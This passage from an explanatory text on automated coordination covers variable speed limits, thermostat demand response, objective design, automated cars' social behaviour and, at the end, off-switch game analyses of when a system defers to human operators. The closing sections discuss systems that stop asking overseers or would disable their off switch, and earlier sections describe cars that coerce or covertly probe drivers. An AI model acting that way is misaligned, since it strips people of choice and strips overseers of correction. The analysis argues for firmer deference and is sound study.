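A correct warning prevents a crash only if drivers act on it. The signs went live in June 2023, and Zhang and colleagues compared crashes in the year before with crashes in the year after. They separately counted crashes that happened when and where the limit was below its maximum. For the earlier year, they ran old traffic data through the algorithm to work out when it would have lowered the limit.

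| State of the limits | Crashes a month before | Crashes a month after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowered, or would have been | 18.4 | 15.8 | −14% |
| At the maximum | 23.6 | 26.5 | +12% |
| Total | 42.0 | 42.3 | +1% |

The paper's abstract reports a 26% reduction in the crash rate, which appears to be the 14% fall added to the 12% rise. The total number of crashes hardly changed while traffic grew by 6.6%, so crashes per vehicle fell by about 5.5%. A more favourable reading is that crashes under lowered limits fell by 24% relative to the trend elsewhere, but this assumes that crashes in slow and free-flowing traffic would otherwise have changed at the same rate.

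These figures are also weak evidence about the AI's effect, because it set the limits for only the last three and a half months of the later year. The older rule set them for the rest. In *AI-Driven Speed Control System Marks One Year of Safer Roads on I-24*, Gigax nevertheless lists the 14% fall among the AI's achievements, alongside 70 million decisions affecting 55 million trips.

A later evaluation for the state has a better design because it includes other roads for comparison. In *Evaluating the Impacts of I-24 Smart Corridor Strategies*, Gu and Han (2025) used crashes on parts of Interstates 40 and 65 to predict how many would have happened on Interstate 24 without the new signs, which also show lane closures. They counted 1,130 rear-end crashes, 14% fewer than the 1,314 they predicted. Sideswipe crashes were 3.2% below the prediction. The larger effect on rear-end crashes makes sense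 because those are the crashes that a warning of slow traffic should prevent.

Some of their other results are less reliable. They report that crashes with suspected serious injuries were 18.1% below the prediction, but their table lists 34 such crashes, more than the 29.3 predicted. An 18.1% reduction would mean 24 crashes. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Signal System Upgrades at Intersections on Tennessee's I-24 Smart Corridor* (2026) gives the same 18.1% as the fall in all crashes. Gu and Han's raw totals also conflict. Crashes listed by severity fall from 2,750 to 2,330, but another table shows all crashes rising from 2,970 in the two years before the signs to 3,046 in the two years after. Gu and Han warn that nobody has fully reconciled the state's crash databases.

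Zhang and colleagues also found that secondary crashes, which happen in the queue or confusion after an earlier crash, halved from 7.2 to 3.6 a month. Gu and Han counted 97 in the year before the signs, 78 in the first year with them and 96 in the second, so the early improvement almost disappeared. The number had also been falling before the signs arrived.

The state transport department's own report, *ATCMTD Final Report for the TDOT Artificial Intelligence-Based Decision Support System (DSS)* (Castro and Barbour, 2025), gives a 7% fall in primary crashes and a 10% fall in rear-end collisions after June 2023, compared with the two and a half years before. The report acknowledges that it is hard to separate the effect of the speed limits from those of construction, the seasons and driver compliance. Together, the three evaluations make it likely that the signs prevented some rear-end crashes,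 but none shows how many more the AI prevented than the older rule would have.

The signs may have made drivers' journeys longer. Gu and Han found that after the signs went live, peak congestion began 20 to 30 minutes earlier and lasted 30 to 60 minutes longer, probably because the system lowers limits early and keeps them low for longer. The average peak journey towards Nashville rose from 29.7 minutes to 32.5 in the first year and then fell to 31.4. But journey times had already been rising by about three minutes a year, and traffic was growing, so the signs may not be the cause.

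This uncertainty is the largest factor in the economic case. Castro and Barbour count savings from reduced delay as well as fewer crashes, and estimate benefits at 4.98 times the cost. Gu and Han found no time savings, so they count none and estimate benefits at 1.13 times the cost.

### Measuring compliance

Gu and Han also measured how well traffic kept to the limits between September 2023 and April 2024, mostly before the AI took over. They compared the average speed in each lane, every 30 seconds, with the posted limit, allowing a margin of 5 miles an hour. Compliance was lowest and most erratic in the fast lane. Median compliance was above 80% in the lane next to the slow lane, and compliance was almost complete in the slow lane. Drivers heading into Nashville in the morning complied less than those heading home in the afternoon, which Gu and Han attributed to people hurrying to work.

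These rates are not comparable to the designers' much lower figure of 5%, which is the share of simulated drivers who choose to obey. A lane's average speed can be under the limit because drivers are obeying or because they are stuck. If traffic is moving at 15 miles an hour where the sign shows 30, everyone counts as compliant. The AI and the older rule also set limits close to the speed of traffic, so speeds match the limits partly because the limits were chosen to fit the traffic.

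To find out how many drivers respond, researchers would need to compare cars with open road ahead as they approach a lowered limit with cars at the same place in similar traffic when the limit is 70. Switching the signs off on randomly chosen days for comparison is difficult because, Castro and Barbour report, the department preferred not to withhold the system's potential benefits from the public.

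Evidence from Virginia suggests that drivers do respond. The Virginia Transportation Research Council's *Operational and Safety Effects of the I–95 Variable Speed Limit System* (2025) found that average speeds changed as traffic moved between free flow and congestion, without speed cameras or extra police. Journeys generally became quicker and more reliable at weekends but sometimes got worse on weekdays. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *A Variable Speed Limit System Implemented on a 15-Mile Section of I-95* (2026) reports that in the first eight months, the rate of fatal and injury crashes was 22% lower than a year earlier and the rate of rear-end crashes was 9% lower. These are simple before-and-after comparisons, with the same weakness as the early Nashville figures.

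Gu and Han recommend police or camera enforcement on Interstate 24 during congestion, because commuters may stop obeying the signs once they learn that nothing happens when they ignore them. But *As speed cameras spread to more states, so does the backlash* (Rose, 2026) reports growing opposition from drivers, although supporters point to clear evidence that cameras make roads safer. Variable limits can also create legal difficulties. *Why Indiana Is Banning Variable Speed Limit Signs* (Clark, 2026) reports that Indiana is abandoning them for this reason two years after installing the signs, even though they worked.

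### Thermostats and car chargers

When demand for electricity approaches the limit of supply, a power company can pay households to use less. In a typical programme, the company raises the thermostat setting by a few degrees for a few hours, or delays the charging of an electric car. The household agrees in advance, but it can usually opt out of a single event by changing the setting back, and it can leave the programme altogether. The company needs to predict both, because it relies on the reduction much as it would on a power station.

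Estimates that assume everyone cooperates can be badly wrong. In *The Human Perils of Scaling Smart Technologies*, Brandon, Clapp and colleagues (2022) gave smart thermostats to randomly chosen households and followed their energy use for 18 months. Engineering models had predicted savings, but the researchers found little evidence of any. Thermostat records showed that people's own adjustments had undone much of the expected benefit.

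Suppose a programme has 10,000 homes and can reduce demand by 0.8 kilowatts in each. If every home has a 20% chance of opting out, about 8,000 stay in and the programme delivers 6.4 megawatts. The general formulas, for N homes that each save r kilowatts and opt out with probability q, are:

Expected reduction = N r (1 − q)

Standard deviation = r √(N q (1 − q)), if homes decide independently

Individual households may be erratic, but their choices cancel out, so the standard deviation is only 40 homes, or 0.032 megawatts, and the reduction will nearly always be between 6.3 and 6.5 megawatts. It would fall below 6 megawatts only if more than 2,500 homes opted out, which is over 12 standard deviations from the average.

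A heatwave affects everybody, so its effect on opt-outs doesn't cancel out across homes. If it raises the opt-out rate to 35%, 6,500 homes take part and the programme delivers 5.2 megawatts. A company that needs 6 megawatts would be 0.8 megawatts short on the kind of day it created the programme for.

When the opt-out rate varies from one event to the next, the variance of the total has two parts:

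Variance = N r² × average of q(1 − q) + N² r² × variance of q

The independent part of the variation comes from people's separate choices, and the shared part comes from causes that affect many homes at once, such as heatwaves. If one event in ten falls in a heatwave, the shared part has a standard deviation of 0.36 megawatts, 11 times that of the independent part. Recruiting more homes shrinks the independent part relative to the total, but not the shared part. The programme delivers an average of 6.28 megawatts across all events, which looks sufficient, but it falls short in every heatwave.

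A survey of individual households would not easily reveal this either, because the correlation between any two homes' decisions is only about 0.01 in this example. A company should therefore estimate opt-outs separately for hot days, long events and several events in a row, instead of using one average rate. It should also measure how much power each home saves on hot days, when air conditioners work harder. If each remaining home saved 0.92 kilowatts instead of 0.8, the programme would still just about reach 6 megawatts.

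The coordinator's own signal can also make many people act at once. Bailey, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *Electric Vehicles and the Energy Transition*, found that cheaper night-time electricity moved car charging out of the evening peak but created a new, larger peak when many cars began charging together. Controlling the chargers centrally avoided the new peak by spreading out the charging, and drivers tolerated this well.

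### Three ways to cover a heatwave

The company in the example could close the gap of 0.8 megawatts with a larger reserve, a better incentive or a rule against opting out:

| Response | What it takes to deliver 6 megawatts in the heatwave |
|---|---|
| Larger reserve | 1,539 more homes, or 0.8 megawatts from another source |
| Better incentives | Opt-outs fall from 35% to 25% |
| No opt-out | At least 7,500 of the 10,000 homes stay in the programme |

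A reserve is the most dependable of these if the cause of the shortfall doesn't affect it too. A worse heatwave would also shrink the contribution from extra homes, while a battery would still deliver its 0.8 megawatts. But the company has to pay for capacity it rarely uses. With 1,539 more homes, for example, the programme would deliver about 7.4 megawatts on an ordinary day, well above what it needs.

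Incentives work better than appeals, though much of the money goes to people who would have stayed anyway. If the company paid $2 per event to every home that stayed in, keeping 7,500 homes would cost $15,000. Only 1,000 of them would have opted out without the payment, so each additional home would cost $15. *Moral Suasion and Economic Incentives* (Ito, Ida and Tanaka, 2018), a field experiment in Japan, found that the effect of asking households to save electricity faded with repeated requests, while higher peak prices had a larger and more lasting effect. *Show Me the Money!* (Bailey, Brown and colleagues, 2023) found that payments changed when people charged their cars, while messages without money had no detectable effect. Drivers went back to their old habits when the payments ended.

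The way people join also affects how many take part. *Default Effects and Follow-on Behaviour* (Fowlie, Wolfram and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in Sacramento with higher electricity prices at peak times. When households had to sign up, about 20% did. When the company enrolled them automatically and let them leave, more than 90% stayed. These households cut their use by less on average, because many had not made an active choice. A company that enrols people automatically should therefore expect a lower r, or it may overestimate how much power the programme will deliver.

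Without the opt-out, the programme would deliver 8 megawatts if every household stayed. If a quarter of them left because of the change, it would deliver exactly 6, even on ordinary days, when it delivered 6.4 with the opt-out. A household that opts out of one event may take part in the next, but one that leaves the programme misses every later event.

Customers in Colorado experienced such a lock in August 2022. The Denver television station KMGH reported that about 22,000 households lost control of their thermostats during what their power company, Xcel Energy, called an energy emergency. They had joined a voluntary programme in return for a $100 credit and $25 a year. Xcel blamed hot weather, heavy air conditioning use and an unexpected outage, and said it was the first time in the programme's six years that customers could not override the setting. Some complained that their homes had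 become uncomfortably hot. After years of being able to override the setting, customers had come to expect that they always could, so a company that wants to keep a lock for emergencies needs to say so when people join and again before it uses one.

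## Weighing efficiency against people's freedom to act

When Xcel locked its customers' thermostats, it put the power supply ahead of their freedom to set the temperature at home. The company's managers could think about that decision before making it. A coordinator at a busy junction has to choose many times an hour between traffic flow and one person's freedom, so its designers have to decide in advance how much each matters. They can write the answer into the coordinator's objective as a weighted sum, a strict order of priorities or a limit.

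Suppose a driver on a side road keeps rolling forward and stopping again. An automated car with the right of way is at the head of a queue of 20 cars. If the coordinator makes it wait until the driver has crossed, each of the 20 cars loses 6 seconds. If the automated car goes, the driver may pull out in front of it, which adds a one-in-a-million chance of an injury.

### Three forms of objective

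A weighted sum converts everything into one unit, such as dollars. Suppose an hour of a person's time is worth $20 and an injury costs $1 million. Waiting delays people by 2 minutes in total, worth $0.67. Going carries a one-in-a-million chance of injury, which costs $1 on average, so the car waits. With 60 cars in the queue, the delay is 6 minutes, worth $2, so the car goes. The decision changes at 30 cars, where the delay is also worth $1.

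Under a strict order of priorities, the coordinator first finds the actions with the lowest risk of injury and considers delay only if several are equally safe. The car therefore waits whether the queue has 20 cars, 60 or 6,000.

The third form is optimisation under a constraint. The coordinator minimises the delay D(u) while keeping the risk R(u) at or below a limit R_max. Suppose 100 of these hesitant drivers reach the junction each day, one at each queue length from 1 to 100 cars. Officials allow the automated cars to go ahead of 20 of them. The coordinator saves the most time by using this allowance when the queue has 81 to 100 cars. If officials allowed one more, an automated car would also go ahead when the queue has 80 cars, which would save $2.67 of delay. This saving is the constraint's shadow price, the value of the delay that a slightly looser limit would avoid. The officials have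 in effect valued an injury at $2.67 million, and a weighted sum using that value would lead to the same decisions.

| Objective | Times a day the car goes first | Delay per day | Extra injuries at 1,000 such junctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict order, safety first | 0 | 8.4 hours | None |
| Limit of 20 a day | 20 | 5.4 hours | One every 50 days |
| Weighted sum, $1 million per injury | 70 | 47 minutes | One every 14 days |

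The main argument for a weighted sum is consistency. If one junction gives up $5 million of people's time for each injury it prevents and another gives up $200,000, shifting some caution from the first to the second would prevent more injuries for the same delay. The main objection is that a weighted sum adds up small losses to many people and weighs them against a large loss to one. In the queue of 60, each driver loses about 3 cents' worth of time, and many people would deny that any number of such losses could justify an injury. Defenders can answer that everyone who drives to a shop already accepts a small risk to others for a small convenience.

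Ranking risk strictly above delay meets the objection but is hard to use in practice. Two actions almost never carry exactly the same risk, so delay would almost never count, and the safest action for a car is often to stay parked. Designers can treat nearly equal risks as equal, but the size of that tolerance then determines how much delay is acceptable. Strict priorities work better for yes-or-no rules, such as keeping warehouse robots out of a section where someone is working.

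A limit is easier for officials to debate, because they can ask whether one extra injury every 50 days is acceptable and use the shadow price to see how much efficiency a stricter limit would sacrifice. The minimum gap between cars is one such limit, and it reduces lane capacity. However, a daily allowance can run out, so a car waits in the evening in a situation where it would have gone in the morning. The coordinator also needs a fallback state for when no action meets the limit.

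These figures include the hesitant driver's safety but not their freedom to take their time. Officials who treat that freedom as a right could protect it with a separate rule, for example that the coordinator must always leave the driver a safe way to refuse.

### Estimating how generous a driver is

How long the automated car has to wait depends partly on whether other drivers make room for it. Psychologists use a measure called social value orientation for how much people care about others' results compared with their own. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, express it as an angle φ and give each driver this utility:

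utility = cos φ × own reward + sin φ × other's reward

The rewards cover things like progress, comfort and distance from other cars. Suppose a driver could drop back to let someone merge, which costs the driver 1 unit and gains the other person 2:

| Orientation | φ | Utility of dropping back |
|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 90° | 2.0 |
| Prosocial | 45° | 0.7 |
| Egoistic | 0° | −1.0 |
| Competitive | −45° | −2.1 |

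Drivers make room if their φ is above about 27°, the angle at which the other person's gain just outweighs their own loss.

The automated car estimates φ from the driver's movements, much as Fisac and colleagues' drone estimated β. β describes how reliably people pursue a goal, while φ describes how much that goal takes other people into account.

Schwarting and colleagues tested this on recordings of 92 merges into congested traffic on US Highway 101. Their baseline assumed that each driver treats the others as obstacles that keep to their lanes. A model in which drivers respond to one another but care only about themselves had 0.947 times the baseline's squared error in predicting positions. Adding the best fixed φ for each encounter reduced this ratio to 0.821, and updating φ continuously reduced it to 0.753. The paper reports the last result as a 25% improvement, though the typical error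 in distance fell by only about 13%.

Merging drivers were more competitive than the drivers they merged in front of. But in one merge, the driver in the main lane looked egoistic at first, became more prosocial after a few seconds and dropped back, then turned egoistic again once the other car had merged. So φ seems to describe a driver's behavior in a particular situation more than a fixed personality. It also can't distinguish generosity from inattention, since a driver who drops back while reading a message looks prosocial.

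Designers can also choose a φ for the automated car, which sets how much weight it gives its passengers' time relative to another driver's. A φ of 45° weights the two equally. Schwarting and colleagues add safety limits to this weighted sum and suggest that a car could become more competitive when merging.

### Planning to change what people do

An automated car can also make another driver give way. In *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016), the car plans for people's reactions using the leader-and-follower model and a reward function learned from human driving. The optimiser produced signals that the researchers had not programmed. The car merged in front of a person to slow them down, blocked two lanes to move them into a third, and backed up slightly at a junction so that they would go first. A user study suggested that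 people responded as intended.

*Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) added deliberate probing. The car earns a reward both for making progress and for becoming less uncertain about the other driver, so it may inch forward at a junction to find out how attentive that driver is. This worked significantly better than watching passively.

People don't always respond as the planner expects. *In the driver's mind* (2024) describes a simulator experiment in which an oncoming automated car varied its movement to influence drivers who were deciding whether to overtake. Their decisions did not change, perhaps because people can't see small changes in speed at that distance, or because the simulator's picture was too coarse. *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* (2026) reports that models of drivers' reactions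 at a junction showed the expected braking and accelerating in 19 of 31 groups.

Even when influence works, it may not respect the person's choice. *Technology autonomy and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as covert influence that targets and exploits weaknesses in people's decision-making. By that standard, backing up at a junction is harmless, because it openly offers the other driver a turn that they can decline. Blocking two lanes is also done openly, so it isn't manipulation, but it is coercion because it takes away the driver's options. Merging in front of someone is ordinary driving if they have room to slow gently, but not if they have to brake hard to avoid a crash, because they haven't agreed to that.

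Probing comes closest to manipulation. The driver doesn't know that the car is testing them, and the planner could learn which drivers are timid and push in front of them more often. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* notes that there is little agreement on which forms of influence, especially nudges, count as manipulative. Designers can still ask whether each manoeuvre would work if the driver knew its purpose, and whether the driver could safely refuse.

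### How people respond to cautious cars

People also learn how automated cars behave, and some take advantage of it. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles*, had people play an online game in which they met an automated car at a one-lane bridge 20 times. Each crossing paid 13 cents minus 1 cent for every two seconds it took. The car nearer the bridge had the right of way, but for 18 of the players the automated car always backed off if they drove onto the bridge out of turn. Once these players discovered this, they tended to go out of turn at every opportunity. One explained that "the other car was completely submissive". In this group, 32% called their own driving fair, while 91% said the car's was.

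For the other 37 players, the automated car retaliated. If a player forced it back in one round, it took the bridge first in the next and crossed slowly, so that the player could earn no more than 2 cents. It chose the plan that was best for itself under that cap, so the punishment was another constrained optimisation. Most of these players stopped pushing in after a few rounds, and 73% called their own driving fair.

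In other simulator research, Zhang, Wu and Mubbala found that drivers were more likely to exploit conservative automated cars, but that aggressive ones led people to make more passive yet riskier manoeuvres, with less time to spare before a collision.

On real roads, the clearest measurement concerns drivers who cut in. Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, compared 706 cut-ins in front of Waymo's automated cars with 3,172 in front of human-driven cars nearby:

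| | In front of a Waymo car | In front of a human driver |
|---|---|---|
| Median gap | 7.58 m | 9.57 m |
| Median gap at similar speeds | 7.51 m | 9.25 m |
| Gaps under 10 m | 68.0% | 51.8% |
| Gaps under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |

Drivers cutting in left about 2 metres less space in front of the automated car, although the very shortest gaps were rarer. Alhuraish and colleagues suggest that drivers may be exploiting a car they know will give way, or may have correctly judged that its reliable braking makes a shorter gap safe. They think the drivers' greater speed relative to the Waymo car supports the first explanation. But a car that cuts in faster than the one behind it is pulling away, which makes a short gap less dangerous. Their check at similar speeds matched cases by the speed of the car behind, not by the difference in speed between the two cars, so part of the 2 metres may have nothing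 to do with automation.

Caution can also surprise people. In *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections*, Rahmani, Xu and colleagues (2024) studied recordings of Waymo and Lyft cars at junctions without traffic lights. The automated cars kept larger safety margins, but their caution could create situations that human drivers did not expect. People nevertheless behaved more consistently around automated cars than around each other. Drivers following a car are particularly at risk when it stops for no reason they can see. Schwarting and colleagues cite a 2018 analysis of crashes involving automated cars in California, in which human drivers had hit the automated car from behind in 57% of cases. Without the same figure for human-driven cars in similar traffic, it is hard to say how many of these collisions were due to caution.

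### Does giving way reward erratic driving?

Economists speak of moral hazard when people take more risks because somebody else bears the consequences. On roads, the argument is that an automated car that always gives way encourages people to push in, which delays the considerate drivers queuing behind it. *A Survey on Autonomous Vehicle Control in the Era of Mixed-Autonomy* (2020) called this a hypothesis because too few automated cars were then on the road to test it.

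*The Impact of Cut-ins on Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Flow* (Song, 2026) models how cut-ins could affect traffic on a whole road. In the model, a driver who wants to cut in expects an automated car to brake and a human driver to hold their speed. The driver therefore accepts a gap of 12 metres in front of an automated car but needs about 23 metres in front of a human driver. Gaps between these sizes form an "exploitation window". When half the cars are automated, the extra braking cuts the road's capacity by about 7%, from 1,400 vehicles an hour to 1,300. The loss is greatest when about 45% are automated, because the road then has many automated cars and many human drivers who cut in front of them. Capacity rises above its original level only when more than 85% are automated.

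The size of this loss depends on strong assumptions. Every human driver in the model knows which cars are automated and acts strategically. If each cut-in disrupts traffic for 5 seconds instead of the assumed 20, the loss shrinks to about 1%. Song's traffic simulation also widens the window, to between 10 and 30 metres, while Alhuraish and colleagues measured a difference of 2 metres between the median gaps. The smallest gap drivers would accept is a different measure from the median gap they do accept, but the contrast suggests the model overstates how differently people treat automated cars.

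Chung, Talebpour and Hamdar (2025) offer a more direct reply in *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic*. They studied 7,636 lane changes in the Waymo data and estimated what each driver gained or lost by cooperating. A social dilemma exists when both drivers would do better by cooperating but one has a reason not to. The reason can be greed, when a driver gains more by pushing in on a cooperative driver, or fear, when a driver loses too much by cooperating with an uncooperative one. The driver changing lanes faced a dilemma in only about 4% of cases, and the driver behind in about 11%. Cases of greed without fear, which fit the moral-hazard argument best, were rare. When the researchers simulated repeated encounters using these estimated gains and losses, cooperation grew whatever the share of automated cars.

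This evidence isn't conclusive either. Chung and colleagues present their work as a method because the Waymo data contain inaccuracies, and the same caution applies to the gaps that Alhuraish and colleagues measured. The estimated payoffs come from drivers who were still getting used to automated cars, and people may become bolder with practice, as the players at the bridge did.

Song proposes that automated cars refuse some cut-ins and keep gaps under 12 metres where people often push in. That is shorter than every minimum gap in the earlier RSS examples at 20 metres a second, even the 12.8 metres for a car with better brakes. Cooper and colleagues' remedy relies on the same driver meeting the same car again. On a public road, a driver usually pushes in on a stranger, so a fleet could retaliate only if its cars shared records of number plates. Retaliating would also delay everyone behind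 the punished driver.

Refusing to give way also deters only people who respond to incentives. Suppose the automated car at the junction, with 20 cars in the queue, goes ahead of ten hesitant drivers to teach them not to hold it up. Each time it accepts $1 of risk to save $0.67 of delay, for a net cost of $3.33 across all ten. If only one of the ten was testing the car on purpose, that driver would have to cause at least five fewer delays later to make up for it. The other nine are lost, distracted or drunk and learn nothing. They also face most of the danger, because a driver who is testing the car is watching it and can stop.

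This is a strong reason to give way in the moment and deal with deliberate exploitation by other means. Police can fine drivers who repeatedly force others to brake, and recordings from the automated cars could serve as evidence. Manufacturers could also make the cars harder to recognise. Chung and colleagues cite a field experiment in which drivers responded differently to automated cars only when they could recognise them by sight. However, careful drivers would then lose a useful warning that the car ahead may stop unexpectedly.

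### Restricting people or absorbing the cost

People who favour restricting drivers can also appeal to freedom. Santoni de Sio and Fossa's *Designing Driving Automation for Human Autonomy* distinguishes the freedom to make driving decisions from the freedom to pursue a good life through mobility. A red light limits a driver's decisions, but it also keeps traffic moving, which helps people get where they want to go. Without such limits, one driver's hesitation can delay 20 others. Coordination also works best when few human drivers remain to disrupt it. In Yi and Wei's city with two bridges, for example, a small automated fleet made journeys longer, while full automation made them shorter.

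The mildest restriction on human drivers is to reserve a lane for automated cars. If a highway has three lanes and 5% of its cars are automated, the other 95% must share two lanes, which then carry 42% more cars each than before. The reserved lane stays emptier than the others until a third of the cars are automated. People who can't afford an automated car would spend longer in traffic.

The benefit to human drivers is also uncertain. In *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had 63 people drive a simulated motorway with one of three reserved-lane layouts or none. The reserved lanes had no detectable effect on safety margins, rear-end conflicts, travel time or workload. As the share of automated trucks rose from 20% to 80%, the time drivers spent at gaps under 1.5 seconds fell from 28.5% to 18.1%. This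 happened because drivers were behind trucks more often and always left more room behind a truck than behind a car, not because they had become more careful. The study could have missed small effects because each group had only 15 to 17 drivers, and the drivers were mostly young people from one university.

The opposite position is that the machine should bear the burden, because companies chose to put automated cars on the road and profit from them, and other drivers never agreed to make way. Carnegie Mellon University's *Playing Nice* describes a policy brief that recommends that automated cars act altruistically to benefit other traffic. In the brief's simulations, the benefits appear when these cars make up 20% to 50% of vehicles. The brief suggests toll exemptions and parking discounts as rewards.

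A machine doesn't mind waiting, though, so the cost always ends up with people. When an automated car gives way, its passengers lose time and so does everyone behind it, including human drivers. *Traffic Flow Analysis in Mixed Environments with Autonomous and Human-Driven Vehicles*, a simulation of a toll road in Jakarta, found that small numbers of cautious automated cars increased delays, congestion and emissions. The large gains came only when they made up more than 90% of traffic. Different policies shift the delay to different people:

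| Policy | Who loses time |
|---|---|
| Automated cars always give way | Their passengers and everyone queuing behind them |
| Automated cars sometimes refuse | The driver who wanted to go first |
| Reserved lanes, few automated cars | Human drivers |
| Automated cars take longer routes | Their passengers |
| Coordinator minimises total delay | People on quiet side roads |

Passengers can agree to a delay in exchange for a lower fare, but human drivers queued behind a cautious car are not offered that choice. Sadigh's *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* describes a ride service that offers routes at different prices and learns how much delay its customers will accept for a lower fare. The lower fare compensates those who choose the slow route for their time.

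People on side roads are easy to overlook because total delay doesn't show how long each person waits. Suppose a driver on a side road could cross now, which would delay 20 cars on the main road by 6 seconds each, or wait 100 seconds for a natural gap. Crossing now causes 120 seconds of delay in total and waiting causes 100, so a coordinator that minimises total delay makes the driver bear all of it. If officials ruled that nobody may wait more than a minute, the coordinator would let the driver cross at once. Total delay would rise by 20 seconds, worth 11 cents, and no one would lose more than 6 seconds.

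At a junction where automated cars book their crossings, the simplest fair rule is first come, first served. *Sharing is Caring* (Buckman, 2019) proposes changing the order when this helps traffic as a whole, but only with swaps that suit the social value orientation of the vehicles involved (how much each driver weighs others' interests against their own). Some swaps delay nobody, such as letting a car go early while the one before it is blocked. Others would make generous drivers wait because they mind it less, which would penalize them for being considerate and let selfish drivers cross sooner. A limit on how often the coordinator can move anyone back would prevent this.

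Santoni de Sio and Fossa also treat the chance to influence transport policy as part of autonomy. Drivers can't negotiate their treatment as they approach a junction, so they need that chance earlier, when officials set the limits. They could use it better if officials published the shadow price of each limit and said who loses time because of it.

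## When the system should defer to a human operator

Unlike drivers at a junction, a human operator can overrule the coordinator. An operator such as a grid engineer or air traffic manager is responsible for the result and often has information the system lacks, but also makes mistakes. Designers need to decide in advance whose choice takes effect when the operator wants a different action from the one the coordinator has calculated to be best.

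### The value of asking first

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, model a robot with three options. It can carry out an action at once, propose the action and wait for a person to allow or forbid it, or switch itself off. The action is worth U to the person, and U is negative if the action does harm. The robot has only a probability distribution for U, while the person can judge it better. Switching off is worth 0. If π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action worth U, the advantage of waiting over the better of the other two options is:

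Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

E stands for the average over the robot's distribution.

Suppose a coordinator can reroute power, which gains 10 with probability 0.8 and loses 20 with probability 0.2. Acting alone has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. An engineer who never errs would allow the action in the good cases and stop it in the bad ones, so asking first has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 = 8. The difference of 4 is the average harm the engineer prevents. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to such a person is never worse than acting alone, and is strictly better whenever the system assigns some probability to both good and bad outcomes.

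Real engineers sometimes stop a good action or allow a bad one. If they do either with probability ε, asking is worth:

0.8 × (1 − ε) × 10 − 0.2 × ε × 20 = 8 − 12ε

Asking is worth more than acting alone, which is worth 4, only while the error rate ε is below one third. At an error rate of 10%, asking is worth 6.8. At 40%, it is worth only 3.2, so the coordinator would do better to act alone.

Stopping good actions and allowing bad ones do different amounts of harm. If the engineer stops good actions with probability ε₁ and allows bad ones with probability ε₂, asking is worth 8 − 8ε₁ − 4ε₂. An overcautious engineer who stops 40% of the good actions but allows only 5% of the bad ones is still worth asking, at 4.6. An engineer who approves everything, perhaps from automation bias, adds nothing, because asking is then worth 4, the same as acting without asking. One who decides by tossing a coin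 lowers the value to 2, because a random veto carries no information about the action. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solves the problem for any distribution and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's best choice depends on only five statistics.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that some people shouldn't be able to switch a system off. Their example is an automated car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear and the toddler's judgement is poor, so it would be irresponsible to offer the child an off switch.

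### When the machine's estimates are wrong

The threshold of one third assumes that the coordinator has correctly estimated the chance of harm, the size of the gains and losses, and the engineer's error rate. If the action is good with probability p, and p is above two thirds so that acting alone is worth something, asking pays while ε is below 2(1 − p)/(2 − p):

| Machine's estimate that the action is good | Highest error rate at which asking pays |
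|---|---|
| 80% | 33% |
| 90% | 18% |
| 95% | 9.5% |
| 99% | 2% |

An overconfident machine therefore stops asking people who could correct it. If it estimates a 95% chance of a good outcome when the true chance is 80%, and the engineer errs 15% of the time, it calculates that acting is worth 8.5 and asking 7.9, so it acts. In fact, acting is worth 4 and asking 6.2. If a bad outcome is also worth −100 rather than the −20 the machine assumed, acting without asking is worth −12.

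Because 8 − 12ε is linear, the coordinator can use its average estimate of the engineer's error rate, ε, and uncertainty affects the decision only if that estimate is biased. There is reason to expect bias against the engineer, because a coordinator that estimates ε from past decisions uses its own model of what matters to judge which were wrong. Suppose an engineer errs in 10% of cases, and in another 25% makes a sound decision for a reason missing from the model, such as a repair crew working near a line. The coordinator counts 35% of the decisions as errors, which is just over the threshold, and stops asking the engineer.

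Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, simulated a robot that uses a person's orders to estimate what the person wants. They first argue against blind obedience. If the robot's model is right, acting on the best possible estimate does at least as well on average as following every order, and does better unless the person never errs. The more erratic the person is, the larger this advantage eventually becomes, though the robot also takes longer to learn from erratic orders.

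The result reverses when the robot's model leaves out things the person cares about. The robot then disobeys more than it should and can do worse than one that simply follows orders. Adding irrelevant considerations to the model is much less harmful. The robot then obeys more than it needs to, but still does better than one that always obeys. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend erring towards a more complex model.

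They also propose a test for whether the robot's model is missing a consideration. The robot obeys its first ten orders regardless. For each order, it works out which preferences would best explain that order alone, and checks whether those preferences would lead to the same action. If they often don't, the model is probably missing something, and the robot goes on obeying. In the simulations, this helped robots whose models were incomplete and did no harm when the models were complete. A coordinator could apply a similar test to an engineer's vetoes, treating a run of vetoes it can't explain as evidence against its own model before it trusts the engineer less.

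*The Veto Variable* (2026) lists further ways the argument from uncertainty can fail. The argument holds only if the robot is uncertain to the right degree and treats human interventions as reasonably rational. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that a person's veto must be the robot's only source of information about the objective. If the robot could learn the same thing elsewhere, it might do best to disable its off switch, gather the information and then decide.

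### The case for firmer deference

These weaknesses support a stronger rule than "ask while ε is below one third". In the example, if the engineer does at least as well as a coin toss, the coordinator loses at most 2 by asking when it should have acted. It can lose 4 by acting when it should have asked, and as much as 20 if the harm is really 100. It is also likely to make this worse mistake more often, since overconfidence and an incomplete model both push it towards acting alone. It can't reliably correct for this, because it would have to use the same faulty model.

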